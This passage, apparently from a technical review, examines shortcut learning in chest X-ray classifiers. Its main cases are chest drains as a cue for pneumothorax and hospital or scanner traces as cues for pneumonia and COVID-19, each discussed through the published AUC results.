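Even when the overall score drops on an outside test, readers can't tell why from that score alone. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained classifiers on Stanford's CheXpert films and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. For the largest training set, the AUC on the mixed test fell from 0.81 on CheXpert to 0.74 on NIH-CXR14. Different scanners, patients or labelling habits could explain that drop. When the positives were split by drain status, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for those with a drain and from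 0.77 to 0.66 for those without, so the gap roughly doubled. The size of that increase is uncertain because the NIH-CXR14 results varied by about 0.03 between repeated trainings, but the classifier clearly did worse without drains at both hospitals.

None of these tests included negatives with drains, so they never compared the hardest pair, a positive without a drain and a negative with one. X-rays taken before treatment in the developers' own emergency department could be a better test of how well a classifier detects new cases than another hospital's entire archive.

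### Positive predictive value and calibration

The drain-only rule flags 2,019 of the SIIM-ACR films, and 1,753 of those are positive, so its positive predictive value is 87%. If 2% of the films were positive instead of half, the positive predictive value would be about 12%.

A useful tool can have a low positive predictive value. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, a model with a specificity of 0.97 has a positive predictive value of 12.5% when 1% of films show a pneumothorax. Its developers wanted to move urgent films up the queue at night, and they considered it reasonable for a radiologist to review about eight flagged films for each true case. Positive predictive value is also calculated only from flagged films, so the 626 pneumothoraces that the drain-only rule missed do not affect its 87%.

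Calibration can look perfect too. If the drain-only rule scores each film with the share of positives worked out earlier for its drain group, 0.87 with a drain and 0.23 without, it is perfectly calibrated on the SIIM-ACR films, both overall and within each group. In the emergency department, it would give all 1,000 patients a score of 0.23, although only 2% have a pneumothorax. Lowering every score to 0.02 would make the rule perfectly calibrated again, but it still couldn't distinguish the 20 patients with a pneumothorax from the other 980.

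Poor calibration doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues found poor calibration in all three of their tests, including one for enlarged hearts that had nothing to do with drains. They note that the number of positives visibly affects the calibration curves. In the pneumothorax test on NIH-CXR14, calibration was slightly better for films with drains.

Sudjianto and Liu recommend reading the AUC alongside the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between score and label, where lower is better. The overall Brier score is the average of the groups' Brier scores, weighted by group size. On the SIIM-ACR films, the calibrated drain-only rule has a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a classifier that gives every film 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.60 on the positives without a drain, which are 13% of the films but account for about half of the total error.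 Calculating the score for this group still requires someone to label the drains.

### When the patient already has a drain

Doctors looking at a follow-up film already know about the pneumothorax, but they want to know whether air remains so that they can decide when to remove the drain or notice that it has blocked. A correct positive report on a film with a drain can therefore be useful.

The shortcut also does harm in this setting, but it causes false alarms instead of misses. Every film shows a drain, so the drain can't distinguish films with remaining air from films without it. On the 2,019 SIIM-ACR films with a drain, the drain-only rule has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and an AUC of 0.5. It wrongly flags all 266 films on which the air has gone or the drain was there for another reason. The mixed classifier, at a cut-off of 0.5, would flag about 223 of them.

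These errors are also hard to see in the overall scores. Both films show a drain in only 8.2% of pairs, and only 11% of negative films have one. The drain-only rule can therefore misclassify every negative film with a drain and still have a specificity of 88.8%.

A false alarm on a follow-up film is usually less dangerous than a missed new pneumothorax. It may lead to another X-ray or an extra day with the drain. But air can build up again if the drain becomes blocked. If a classifier has reported air on every film since the drain went in, another positive report won't alert staff to the change.

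## What did tests of pneumothorax classifiers find?

Between 2019 and 2022, research groups in Adelaide, Munich and Copenhagen sorted chest films by whether they showed a drain, then compared how well pneumothorax classifiers did on each group. The classifiers did clearly better on pneumothorax cases with a drain than on those without. All were convolutional networks trained mostly on labels extracted from radiology reports, so the results describe the models of those years.

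### A radiologist reads the errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published the earliest of these results in 2019 and a longer version in 2020. They used a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, that another researcher had trained on NIH-CXR14. The model was a copy of CheXNet, which a Stanford group had released in 2017, claiming that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists do.

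Oakden-Rayner looked for patterns in examples of the network's misses and false alarms. Pneumothoraces without a drain were unusually common among the misses. She then labelled the films in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The AUCs in the previous section, 0.94 for positives with a drain and 0.77 for positives without one, are based on those labels.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report sensitivities at a specificity of 50%, a cut-off low enough that the network wrongly flags half of the negative films. Even at this cut-off, it missed 15% of the positive films without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

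Like the three AUCs in the previous section, these sensitivities do not fit the reported 80% share of positives with drains. At a single cut-off, the overall sensitivity is the average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted by their sizes. For the overall figure to be 94%, about 64% of the positives must have a drain, or between 57% and 71% allowing for rounding. Pedersen and colleagues counted 63.5%, which fits both the sensitivities and the AUCs. So the AUCs are probably sound, and the 80% probably describes a different set of films.

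### How much could wrong labels explain?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the 90% and 60% from the first section as positive predictive values for films with and without drains. But these figures nearly match the results of Oakden-Rayner's label check, which suggests that they describe the labels rather than the network. If so, four in ten of the films labelled positive without a drain showed no visible pneumothorax.

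That alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose the network recognised real pneumothoraces equally well with and without a drain, with an AUC of 0.94, and ranked the wrongly labelled films like any other negatives, with an AUC of 0.5. The measured AUC for positives without a drain would then be

$$0.6 \times 0.94 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.76$$

which is almost exactly the 0.77 that they found.

However, the 60% figure may be based on only about ten films. If 85% of the labels were correct, the same calculation would give 0.87, and more than half the gap would remain. The wrongly labelled films are also unlikely to look like ordinary negatives, because a radiologist had some reason to mention a pneumothorax in the report. Still, the 2019 result can't distinguish a network that relies on drains from one tested against bad labels.

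The group's clustering experiment offers some evidence about the network itself. For every positive film in the test set, they took the features that the network computes just before its final score. They sorted these with k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters by how close together they are. They tried two to five clusters and looked for a pair, each with more than 100 films, that had very different error rates. Drains appeared on 17% of the films in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

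The clustering program had no drain labels, so the network's features must reflect either drains or something that usually accompanies them. The procedure is unreliable, however. On a collection of bone X-rays, it produced a high-error group and a low-error group with nearly the same share of metal implants (29% and 26%), even though the network recognised implants far more easily than other abnormalities.

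### Negatives with drains

A better test needs films that people have checked by eye, including negatives with drains and positives without them. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues assembled such a collection in Munich. It has 6,434 films of patients lying down, 1,652 with a pneumothorax and 4,782 without. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues used films from the same collection in 2021.

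In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022), two fourth-year medical students labelled each film for pneumothorax, its size and any drain. The students measured size as the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall. A radiology resident supervised them for roughly the first 50 films and then reviewed the doubtful ones, about 10 to 20% of the total.

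The table shows the make-up of the one-sided cases and the negatives, along with CheXNet's AUCs. The last column covers only the hardest pairing, which compares positives without a drain to negatives with a drain.

| Widest gap | With drain | Without drain | Share with drain | AUC, all films | AUC, hardest pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 cm | 446 | 170 | 72% | 0.722 | 0.593 |
| 1–2 cm | 341 | 107 | 76% | – | 0.483 |
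| over 2 cm | 295 | 117 | 72% | 0.818 | 0.550 |
| no pneumothorax | 627 | 4,155 | 13% | | |

Rueckel and colleagues tested another public copy of CheXNet and a network by Guendel and colleagues, which was trained on NIH-CXR14 and on films from an American cancer screening trial. Across all one-sided cases, CheXNet's AUC was 0.765 and the other network's was 0.704. Both did better on large pneumothoraces than on small ones. The AUC was higher for gaps over two centimetres than for gaps under one centimetre, by about 0.10 for CheXNet and about 0.07 for the other network.

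Drains affected CheXNet's performance much more than the size of the pneumothorax did. For pneumothoraces over two centimetres, its AUC was 0.875 when only the positives had drains and 0.550 when only the negatives had them. In the second case, the network could barely tell positives from negatives, even though pneumothoraces that large are not subtle.

Rueckel and colleagues conclude that this pairing "completely eliminated" the classifiers' ability to find a pneumothorax. For CheXNet, that is right for the two larger sizes, where the 95% confidence intervals include 0.5. It is slightly too strong for the smallest size, where the interval runs from 0.542 to 0.644, so the network kept a little of its ability. Nobody has a good explanation for why detection was best for the smallest pneumothoraces in this pairing, and it may be chance.

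The two AUCs for large pneumothoraces also allow a rough estimate of how much a drain is worth to the network. Assume that CheXNet's scores, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width in every group, and that a drain and a pneumothorax each shift the curve by a fixed amount. An AUC of 0.875 means that the two shifts together come to about 1.63 standard deviations. An AUC of 0.550 means that the pneumothorax shifts the score by about 0.18 standard deviations more than the drain does. Solving the two equations gives

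$$\text{pneumothorax over 2 cm} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad \text{drain} \approx 0.72$$

A drain therefore raised the score about four fifths as much as a large pneumothorax did.

These shifts predict an AUC of 0.74 for pairs of films in which both have a drain or neither does. The published figures fit this simple model well. The overall AUC of 0.818 is a weighted average over the four kinds of pair, and subtracting the contributions of the two kinds with known AUCs leaves an average of 0.743 for the pairs with matching drain status.

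CheXNet still relied less on drains than the drain-only rule and "mixed" classifier in the previous section, which score 0 and 0.16 in the hardest pairing. CheXNet may have failed to recognise some drains, or drains and pneumothorax may have occurred together less often in its training films than in the SIIM-ACR subset.

### Emergency films without any drains

Rudolph and colleagues' CheXNet results for the Munich films repeat those of 2020, so they are not a second confirmation. But their paper adds 563 upright films from the hospital's emergency unit, which are much closer to the situation in which a missed pneumothorax matters most. The films used to test for pneumothorax showed no drains or other foreign material. Three experienced radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote.

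On these films, CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.651 to 0.787). The CheXNet developers had reported 0.889 on NIH-CXR14. Three radiology residents reached 0.964 when their ratings were combined, and three residents from other specialties reached 0.837. These results suggest that the network's opinion would be of little use to a doctor in training who isn't specialising in radiology.

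A fall of 0.17 between hospitals doesn't by itself implicate the drain, since the patients, equipment and labels changed too. The other findings that Rudolph and colleagues tested make these explanations less likely, since the same network analysed the same films:

| Finding | Published AUC | AUC on emergency films |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.889 | 0.719 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.864 | 0.897 |
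| Consolidation | 0.790 | 0.873 |
| Pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.876 |
| Infiltration | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Nodule | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Mass | 0.868 | 0.750 |

Only the figures for pneumothorax and mass fell, which suggests that unfamiliar equipment or patients didn't confuse the network in general, since that should have lowered most of the figures. The figure for mass may have fallen because Rudolph and colleagues compared the network's mass score with a reference standard for lung nodules of all kinds. For pneumothorax, the missing drains are the obvious candidate, though the comparison can't prove they were the cause. Wrong labels in NIH-CXR14 could also have made the network worse at recognizing an undrained pneumothorax.

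The human readers may have had an advantage. A radiology resident preselected the films, and Rudolph and colleagues warn that clear-cut findings may be overrepresented. The radiologists who set the reference standard had also trained the radiology residents. Neither point explains why the network did so much worse on pneumothorax than on effusions or pneumonia.

### More training films

CheXNet was trained on only a few thousand positives, so its trouble with undrained pneumothoraces might have been due to a shortage of examples. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues varied the amount of training data, training DenseNet-121 networks on 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 CheXpert films, half of them labelled positive. They repeated each training three times with a different sample. They resized the films to 512 by 512 pixels, a finer resolution than many networks use.

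Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled drains on the CheXpert test films and excluded any film they could not agree on. For NIH-CXR14, Oakden-Rayner provided her own drain labels. The table shows the mean AUC for positives with and without a drain, each compared with 300 negatives without a drain.

| Training films | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
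| CheXpert, with drain | 0.802 | 0.831 | 0.848 | 0.847 |
| CheXpert, without drain | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| *Gap* | *0.104* | *0.109* | *0.090* | *0.080* |
| NIH-CXR14, with drain | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| NIH-CXR14, without drain | 0.582 | 0.633 | 0.644 | 0.655 |
| *Gap* | *0.171* | *0.135* | *0.124* | *0.156* |

Training on more data raised the AUC for both groups of positives, but most of the gap between them remained. On CheXpert, the gap shrank by about a quarter as the training set grew sixfold. On NIH-CXR14, it shrank and then grew again, but the results varied too much between trainings to show a clear trend. In both archives, a network trained on 24,000 films did worse on positives without a drain than a network trained on 4,000 films did on positives with one.

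This result could mean that the networks relied on drains, or that positives without a drain were harder to classify or more often mislabelled. The experiment also had no negatives with drains and did not control for the size of the pneumothorax.

One result from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues doesn't fit well with the earlier clustering. They drew a two-dimensional map of one network's internal features, and the positives with and without drains largely overlapped. Reducing so many features to two dimensions loses a lot of information, and a network can use a feature that doesn't stand out on such a map. But the map doesn't support the idea that drain status dominates how the network represents a film.

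*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) still found the effect in a pneumothorax classifier that software agents programmed to a clinician's instructions. Before they corrected for drains, 40% of its false alarms were on films with a drain, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role.

### Are pneumothoraces without a drain just smaller?

Doctors often leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder for both radiologists and networks to detect. X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain might therefore score lower because the pneumothorax is smaller rather than because the drain is missing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference they measured.

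In the two collections with size measurements, undrained pneumothoraces are not smaller on the films than drained ones, so the objection does not hold there. In the Munich collection, drains appear with 72% of one-sided pneumothoraces under one centimetre, 76% of those between one and two, and 72% of those over two. In the half of that collection that Rueckel and colleagues held back for testing in 2021, the shares range from 72% to 78%, again with no steady rise with size. The earlier counts from SIIM-ACR show the share falling slightly as size increases.

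This is probably because drains shrink the large pneumothoraces they are used to treat. In an archive full of follow-up films, treatment has already removed most of the original size difference between drained and undrained pneumothoraces.

Pneumothorax size, at least as measured here, would not by itself create a gap in AUC between positives with a drain and those without, because the two groups have similar mixes of sizes. CheXNet's AUC on the Munich films was 0.722 for the smallest pneumothoraces and 0.818 for the largest, and its overall AUC of 0.765 implies about 0.776 for those in between. Weighting these three values by the mix of sizes in each group gives 0.765 for both.

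Classifiers also did worse without a drain when tests compared only pneumothoraces in the same size range. CheXNet's fall from 0.875 to 0.550 was for pneumothoraces over two centimetres. Li and colleagues looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR. SegFormer, which they trained from scratch as a baseline for newer models, detected 91% of those with a drain and 46% of those without.

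That result also partly addresses the concern about labels, because radiologists had outlined the air on every positive film in SIIM-ACR. The group without a drain is small, with 138 films in all and fewer than 30 in each round of testing, but the confidence intervals are far apart (88–94% and 35–53%).

Small pneumothoraces without a drain could be fainter than those with one, even at the same measured size. Li and colleagues also trained SegFormer to outline the air, and if undrained cases were harder to see, its outlines should have been worse on films without a drain. Their overlap with the radiologists' outlines was 0.31 on films without a drain and 0.25 on films with one. Both values are poor and their confidence intervals overlap, so the safest reading is that the two kinds of film were about equally hard to outline. Yet the version of the network trained only to detect whether a pneumothorax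 was present found twice as many of those with a drain as of those without.

Rudolph and colleagues observed that, with the positives unchanged, CheXNet did worse as the share of negative films with drains went up. The size of a pneumothorax can't explain this either, because negative films have no pneumothorax. Something about the films with drains must have raised their scores.

### Air that nobody can see, and other company the drain keeps

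One possible explanation is leftover air. After a drain has removed most of the air, a little may remain that does not show clearly on the film. Rueckel and colleagues point out that some of the Munich images with drains that were labelled negative may therefore be positive. If so, a network that gave them high scores would be correct despite disagreeing with the reference standard.

Leftover air can't account for much of the result for large pneumothoraces. CheXNet's AUC for these was about 0.74 when the two films had matching drain status and 0.55 in the hardest pairing. If the network did not rely on drains at all, that drop would require about four in five of the negatives with a drain to contain air that the network scored like a gap of over two centimetres. The students and the resident would not have missed that many. Rueckel and colleagues also doubt that an algorithm could detect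 air that radiologists can't see. Leftover air is harder to rule out as an explanation for the smallest pneumothoraces, because a few millimetres of it can resemble a new small case.

The size measurements are also crude, because the gap at the side of the chest does not reflect air in front of the lung. The amount of air can therefore differ considerably between two films in the same size band. This would matter if drains removed air from the front and side at different rates, which none of these groups examined.

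The least settled question is what the networks responded to. Patients with a drain differ from other patients in many visible ways. They may have air under the skin around the wound, surgical clips, bruised lung, other tubes, or electrodes for heart monitoring. Rudolph and colleagues note that their annotations leave out catheters and electrodes, among other features. A network could learn any of these as a sign of pneumothorax, and its performance would then differ between films with and without a drain even if it ignored the drain itself. Using films from patients lying down removes one difference, the patient's position, but not the rest.

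Whether the network relied on the drain or on the clips and electrodes around it matters a great deal for fixing the network, because a method that removes only the drain's influence would leave the others in place. It matters little for an untreated patient in an emergency department, who probably has none of them. Telling these influences apart would require pairs of X-rays that are identical except for the drain, but the Adelaide, Munich and Copenhagen groups all used X-rays as the hospitals had taken them.

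## Which other shortcuts have been found in chest X-ray classifiers?

Like chest drains, other medical devices can predict a label without being evidence of the disease. So can traces of where and how staff took the film, and signs of the patient's sex or race. In the best-measured cases, which involve pneumonia and COVID-19, a network could raise its score by recognising where a film came from.

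### Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 films from three American hospital systems. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the NIH Clinical Center and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. Part of the difference is real, since most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels were also broader, because they counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

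Zech and colleagues trained copies of CheXNet on films from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana films for testing. The table shows the AUCs for pneumonia.

| Training films | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

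The network trained on both hospitals performed by far the best on the pooled films. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained there alone, so it had not become better at recognising pneumonia in either place. It had instead learned to give Mount Sinai films higher scores than NIH films.

Recognizing which hospital a film came from can greatly improve a classifier's score on the pooled test. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. About 92% of the positives came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negatives from NIH, and the rule's AUC is the average of those two shares.

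The formula for four kinds of pair, used earlier for drains, can also be used to estimate how strongly the network did this. Roughly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test consist of a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked about 99% of these pairs correctly, compared with 73% of pairs within NIH and 81% within Mount Sinai.

The AUC of the network trained on both hospitals dropped from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana. The drop mainly means that the pooled test had exaggerated how good the network was. It doesn't show that the shortcut made the network worse at a new hospital, since 0.815 was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, although that comparison is imprecise because only 39 Indiana films were positive.

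A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases. The scores for ranking by hospital alone are calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate, and the other two columns are measured AUCs.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
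|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates, the network did equally well at the training hospitals and in Indiana. Each of the four unbalanced sets raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana by 0.03 to 0.09. The confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap, so the size of the loss is uncertain, though its direction was consistent.

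### The metal marker

Radiographers place a small metal marker at the edge of the film to show the patient's left or right side. It appears as a bright letter, usually near a corner, and its style and position differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of the Indiana films. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its predictions often highlighted the marker.

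Covering the marker would not have hidden the hospital from the network. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The regions aren't independent, because each one in the network's last layer also draws on its surroundings, but some trace of the hospital was evidently spread over most of the film. Zech and colleagues suggest that this trace comes from differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

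The heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they can't show that the pneumonia network used the marker. A direct test would change the marker on a film and check whether the diagnosis changes. A group at the University of Washington did this with COVID-19 classifiers.

### COVID-19 films from separate sources

In early 2020 few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available, and several groups trained classifiers on positives from one source and negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positives came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negatives were the NIH-CXR14 films, the most recent from 2015. A classifier could therefore separate positives from negatives perfectly by identifying the source of each image.

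They built a second dataset from Spanish films, in which positives and negatives should have been harder to tell apart. It combined 1,596 positives from hospitals in the Valencia region with 96,270 negatives from PadChest, which comes from a single hospital in the same region. The negative films were still older, since PadChest ends in 2017.

Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out films from the same dataset and poorly on films from the other. DeGrave and colleagues say that the networks trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance. If this means performance above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, a nearly perfect AUC would have fallen to about 0.75.

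DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks, which some researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, had just as large a drop. The two datasets also defined a positive differently. Films chosen for publication usually show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

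To see what the networks used, researchers made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive film, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

They then trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negatives so that they looked like positives, and vice versa. The redrawn films had whiter or darker lungs, as real disease would produce, but their markers and borders also changed. The classifiers usually assigned a redrawn film to its new class, which shows that they relied mostly on features the network had changed. Because those features included the lungs, the test doesn't show how much the classifiers relied on signs of disease and how much on shortcuts.

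DeGrave and colleagues isolated the effect of side markers by swapping them between a COVID-19-positive film and a negative one, leaving the rest of both films unchanged. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative film's score more.

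Shoulders had a similar effect. They tended to be at the top edge of the positive films and slightly lower in the negatives. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners multiplied its predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. These figures come from individual films, so they show that the networks could respond to markers and shoulders but not how much either mattered on average.

A test at one outside hospital would not have exposed all of these shortcuts. COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients were positioned differently in both datasets, so a network that learned this cue from one dataset could use it on the other. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, also kept working on the other dataset. Some of the COVID-19 networks' performance on outside data may therefore rest on such cues. DeGrave and colleagues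 conclude that only a minority of these networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much each cue contributed.

Some later collections were better than others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in four COVID-19 collections. It found both in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in the three assembled by medical professionals. It did not check markers or patients' positions.

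### A fracture classifier that fails elsewhere

*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an even steeper fall for fractures. The paper's version of CheXNet had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out films from the archive it was trained on, but 0.51 on films from NIH and 0.55 on films from PadChest, both close to guessing.

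A second network did better than CheXNet on the same outside films, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.78. It had learned from boxes that radiologists drew around each fracture, but it also had a different design and used larger images, so the boxes may not explain the whole difference. Luo and colleagues attribute CheXNet's failure to shortcuts and mention hospital markers as a known example, but the AUCs don't show which cue CheXNet used for fractures.

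### Scanner make and portable films

Differences between machines also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network sorted portable films by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department and made no mistakes on 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the ward films (41.1%) than on the emergency films (32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could have used the department as a cue. Zech and colleagues later looked through the films and found that the task was easy because the two departments had machines from different manufacturers and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

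In PadChest, a classifier could use the make of the scanner as a cue for pneumothorax. About half of the films that Pedersen and colleagues used came from a Philips machine and the rest from one made by Imaging Dynamics Company. Pneumothorax was about nine times as common on the Philips films, with 344 positives compared with 39.

Their MedCLIP-based classifier had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.801 on the Philips films and 0.852 on the IDC films, but 0.875 on all films together. An overall AUC above both group AUCs is a warning sign, because it means the classifier did best on pairs that mix the two groups. By the same pair formula, the AUC for Philips positives against IDC negatives must have been between 0.94 and 0.99.

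By comparison, enlarged hearts were almost equally common on films from the two makes of scanner, so the make could not help a classifier predict them. The overall AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.905, between the 0.893 for Philips and the 0.917 for IDC.

A scanner shortcut would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive. The test set had just 82 positives, four of them from the IDC machine. The Philips machine may also have been used for sicker patients, whose films would show more drains and larger pneumothoraces. Even if the classifier did recognise the scanner, Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether it did so from image noise or from the letter "R" in the corner of the IDC films.

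The evidence that classifiers use portable films as a cue is even weaker. The X-ray beam normally passes from back to front on a standing film but from front to back on a portable one, which makes the heart look larger. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can recognise the direction of the beam, even at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia classifier could learn to give portable films higher scores, because staff use portable machines for the sickest patients. Neither group measured how much a diagnosis depended on the type of film.

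### Pacemakers, tubes and wires

Wires and tubes are more common on X-rays of very ill patients, so they correlate with many disease labels. Classifiers have reportedly used heart monitor wires as a cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. They could also use pacemakers as a cue for an enlarged heart and breathing tubes as a cue for pneumonia.

For pacemakers and breathing tubes, this is an inference from how networks learn rather than a measured result. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) list scanner type, text markers, chest drains and ink marks on skin as known shortcuts in medical images. Chest drains are the only implanted or inserted device on their list. A test like the one in Munich is difficult partly because it needs separate labels for each device, which CheXpert doesn't have.

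A pacemaker would also be a different kind of cue from a drain. A doctor inserts a drain to treat the pneumothorax on the film, but a pacemaker may have been in place for years before anyone asks whether the heart is enlarged. In that case it is part of the patient's history that a doctor could use too, and a classifier isn't obviously wrong to use it. Using it would become harmful if the classifier scored patients without a pacemaker too low.

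### Sex, race and what a network merely recognises

Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. Achara and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks also predicted race from several kinds of medical image, even when human experts saw no sign of it. Neither result shows that a network's diagnosis depends on sex or race.

A network *encodes* an attribute if a small classifier can predict that attribute from the network's internal features. It *relies* on the attribute if changing the attribute, but not the disease, would change the network's score for that disease. Researchers have to edit the X-ray or change the mix of patients in the training data to show reliance.

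Achara and colleagues found some evidence that classifiers rely on sex as a shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on CheXpert X-rays, varying how closely sex and the label were linked. They then compared the image regions that mattered for detecting fluid with those that mattered for recognising sex. How well the regions matched depended on how closely sex and the label were linked in training. This is a correlation between maps of important regions, so it is weaker evidence than a marker swap.

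In tests on clinical tasks, models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. In a study of artificial brain scans, the network did not use all the information it had encoded. A gap in performance between men and women can also have an indirect cause. Researchers traced one such gap, in pneumothorax detection, to chest drains.

If a network did use sex to predict pneumothorax, it could be less accurate at another hospital. Pedersen and colleagues report that 3.7% of women's films and 2.7% of men's films are positive in their NIH-CXR14 training set, whereas in PadChest the rate is higher for men, at 0.45% compared with 0.27% for women. They found no notable difference between the AUCs for men and women in NIH-CXR14, but comparing AUCs within each group can miss a shortcut, as it can with drains.

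Classifiers may also use text printed in the corner of a film as a shortcut. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network that divides an image into patches and weighs them against each other using 144 components called attention heads. One head concentrated on the top left corner, where many films have printed text, in 62% of 200 COVID-19 films and 79% of 200 NIH films. When the researchers painted over the text, the head gave more weight to the lungs.

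They then switched off this head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed on 4.9% of the films for which the head had focused on the corner and on 5.2% of the others. When they also switched off two other suspect heads, these figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the diagnoses had depended on these heads picking up the text in the corner, more of them should have changed in the first group.

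Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in several places, so removing three heads isn't enough. It's equally possible that the text never affected the diagnoses much. They had found the head in a network trained on ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays, so its attention to high-contrast corners didn't come from disease labels. A better test would be to paint over the text and check the diagnosis rather than the attention.

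### Which cues survive a move to another hospital

The cues differ in how strongly they are linked to a label and in whether the link holds elsewhere. The table gives the odds of a positive label with the cue divided by the odds without it, calculated from the published counts and rates. A cue with a high ratio could help a network predict the label, but the ratio doesn't prove that any network used the cue.

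| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | At a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the film | COVID-19 (first dataset) | unlimited | link disappears |
| Mount Sinai rather than NIH | pneumonia | 43 | link disappears |
| Visible drain, SIIM-ACR | pneumothorax | 22 | link remains |
| Philips rather than IDC scanner, PadChest | pneumothorax | 9 | depends on who uses which machine |
| Ward rather than emergency department | pneumonia | 1.4 | may remain, but the films will look different |
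| Female rather than male, NIH-CXR14 | pneumothorax | 1.4 | may reverse (0.6 in PadChest) |

A network that depends on a local marker or on one hospital's image processing is likely to do worse on films without them. Developers can discover this by testing it on films from other hospitals. The same problem can occur at a hospital that uses only its own classifier, because it may replace a scanner or move one to another department.

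A model's reliance on chest drains is harder to expose by testing it on X-rays from other hospitals, since those hospitals use drains too. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models using cues from common medical practice "may even generalize well" while being of little use to doctors.

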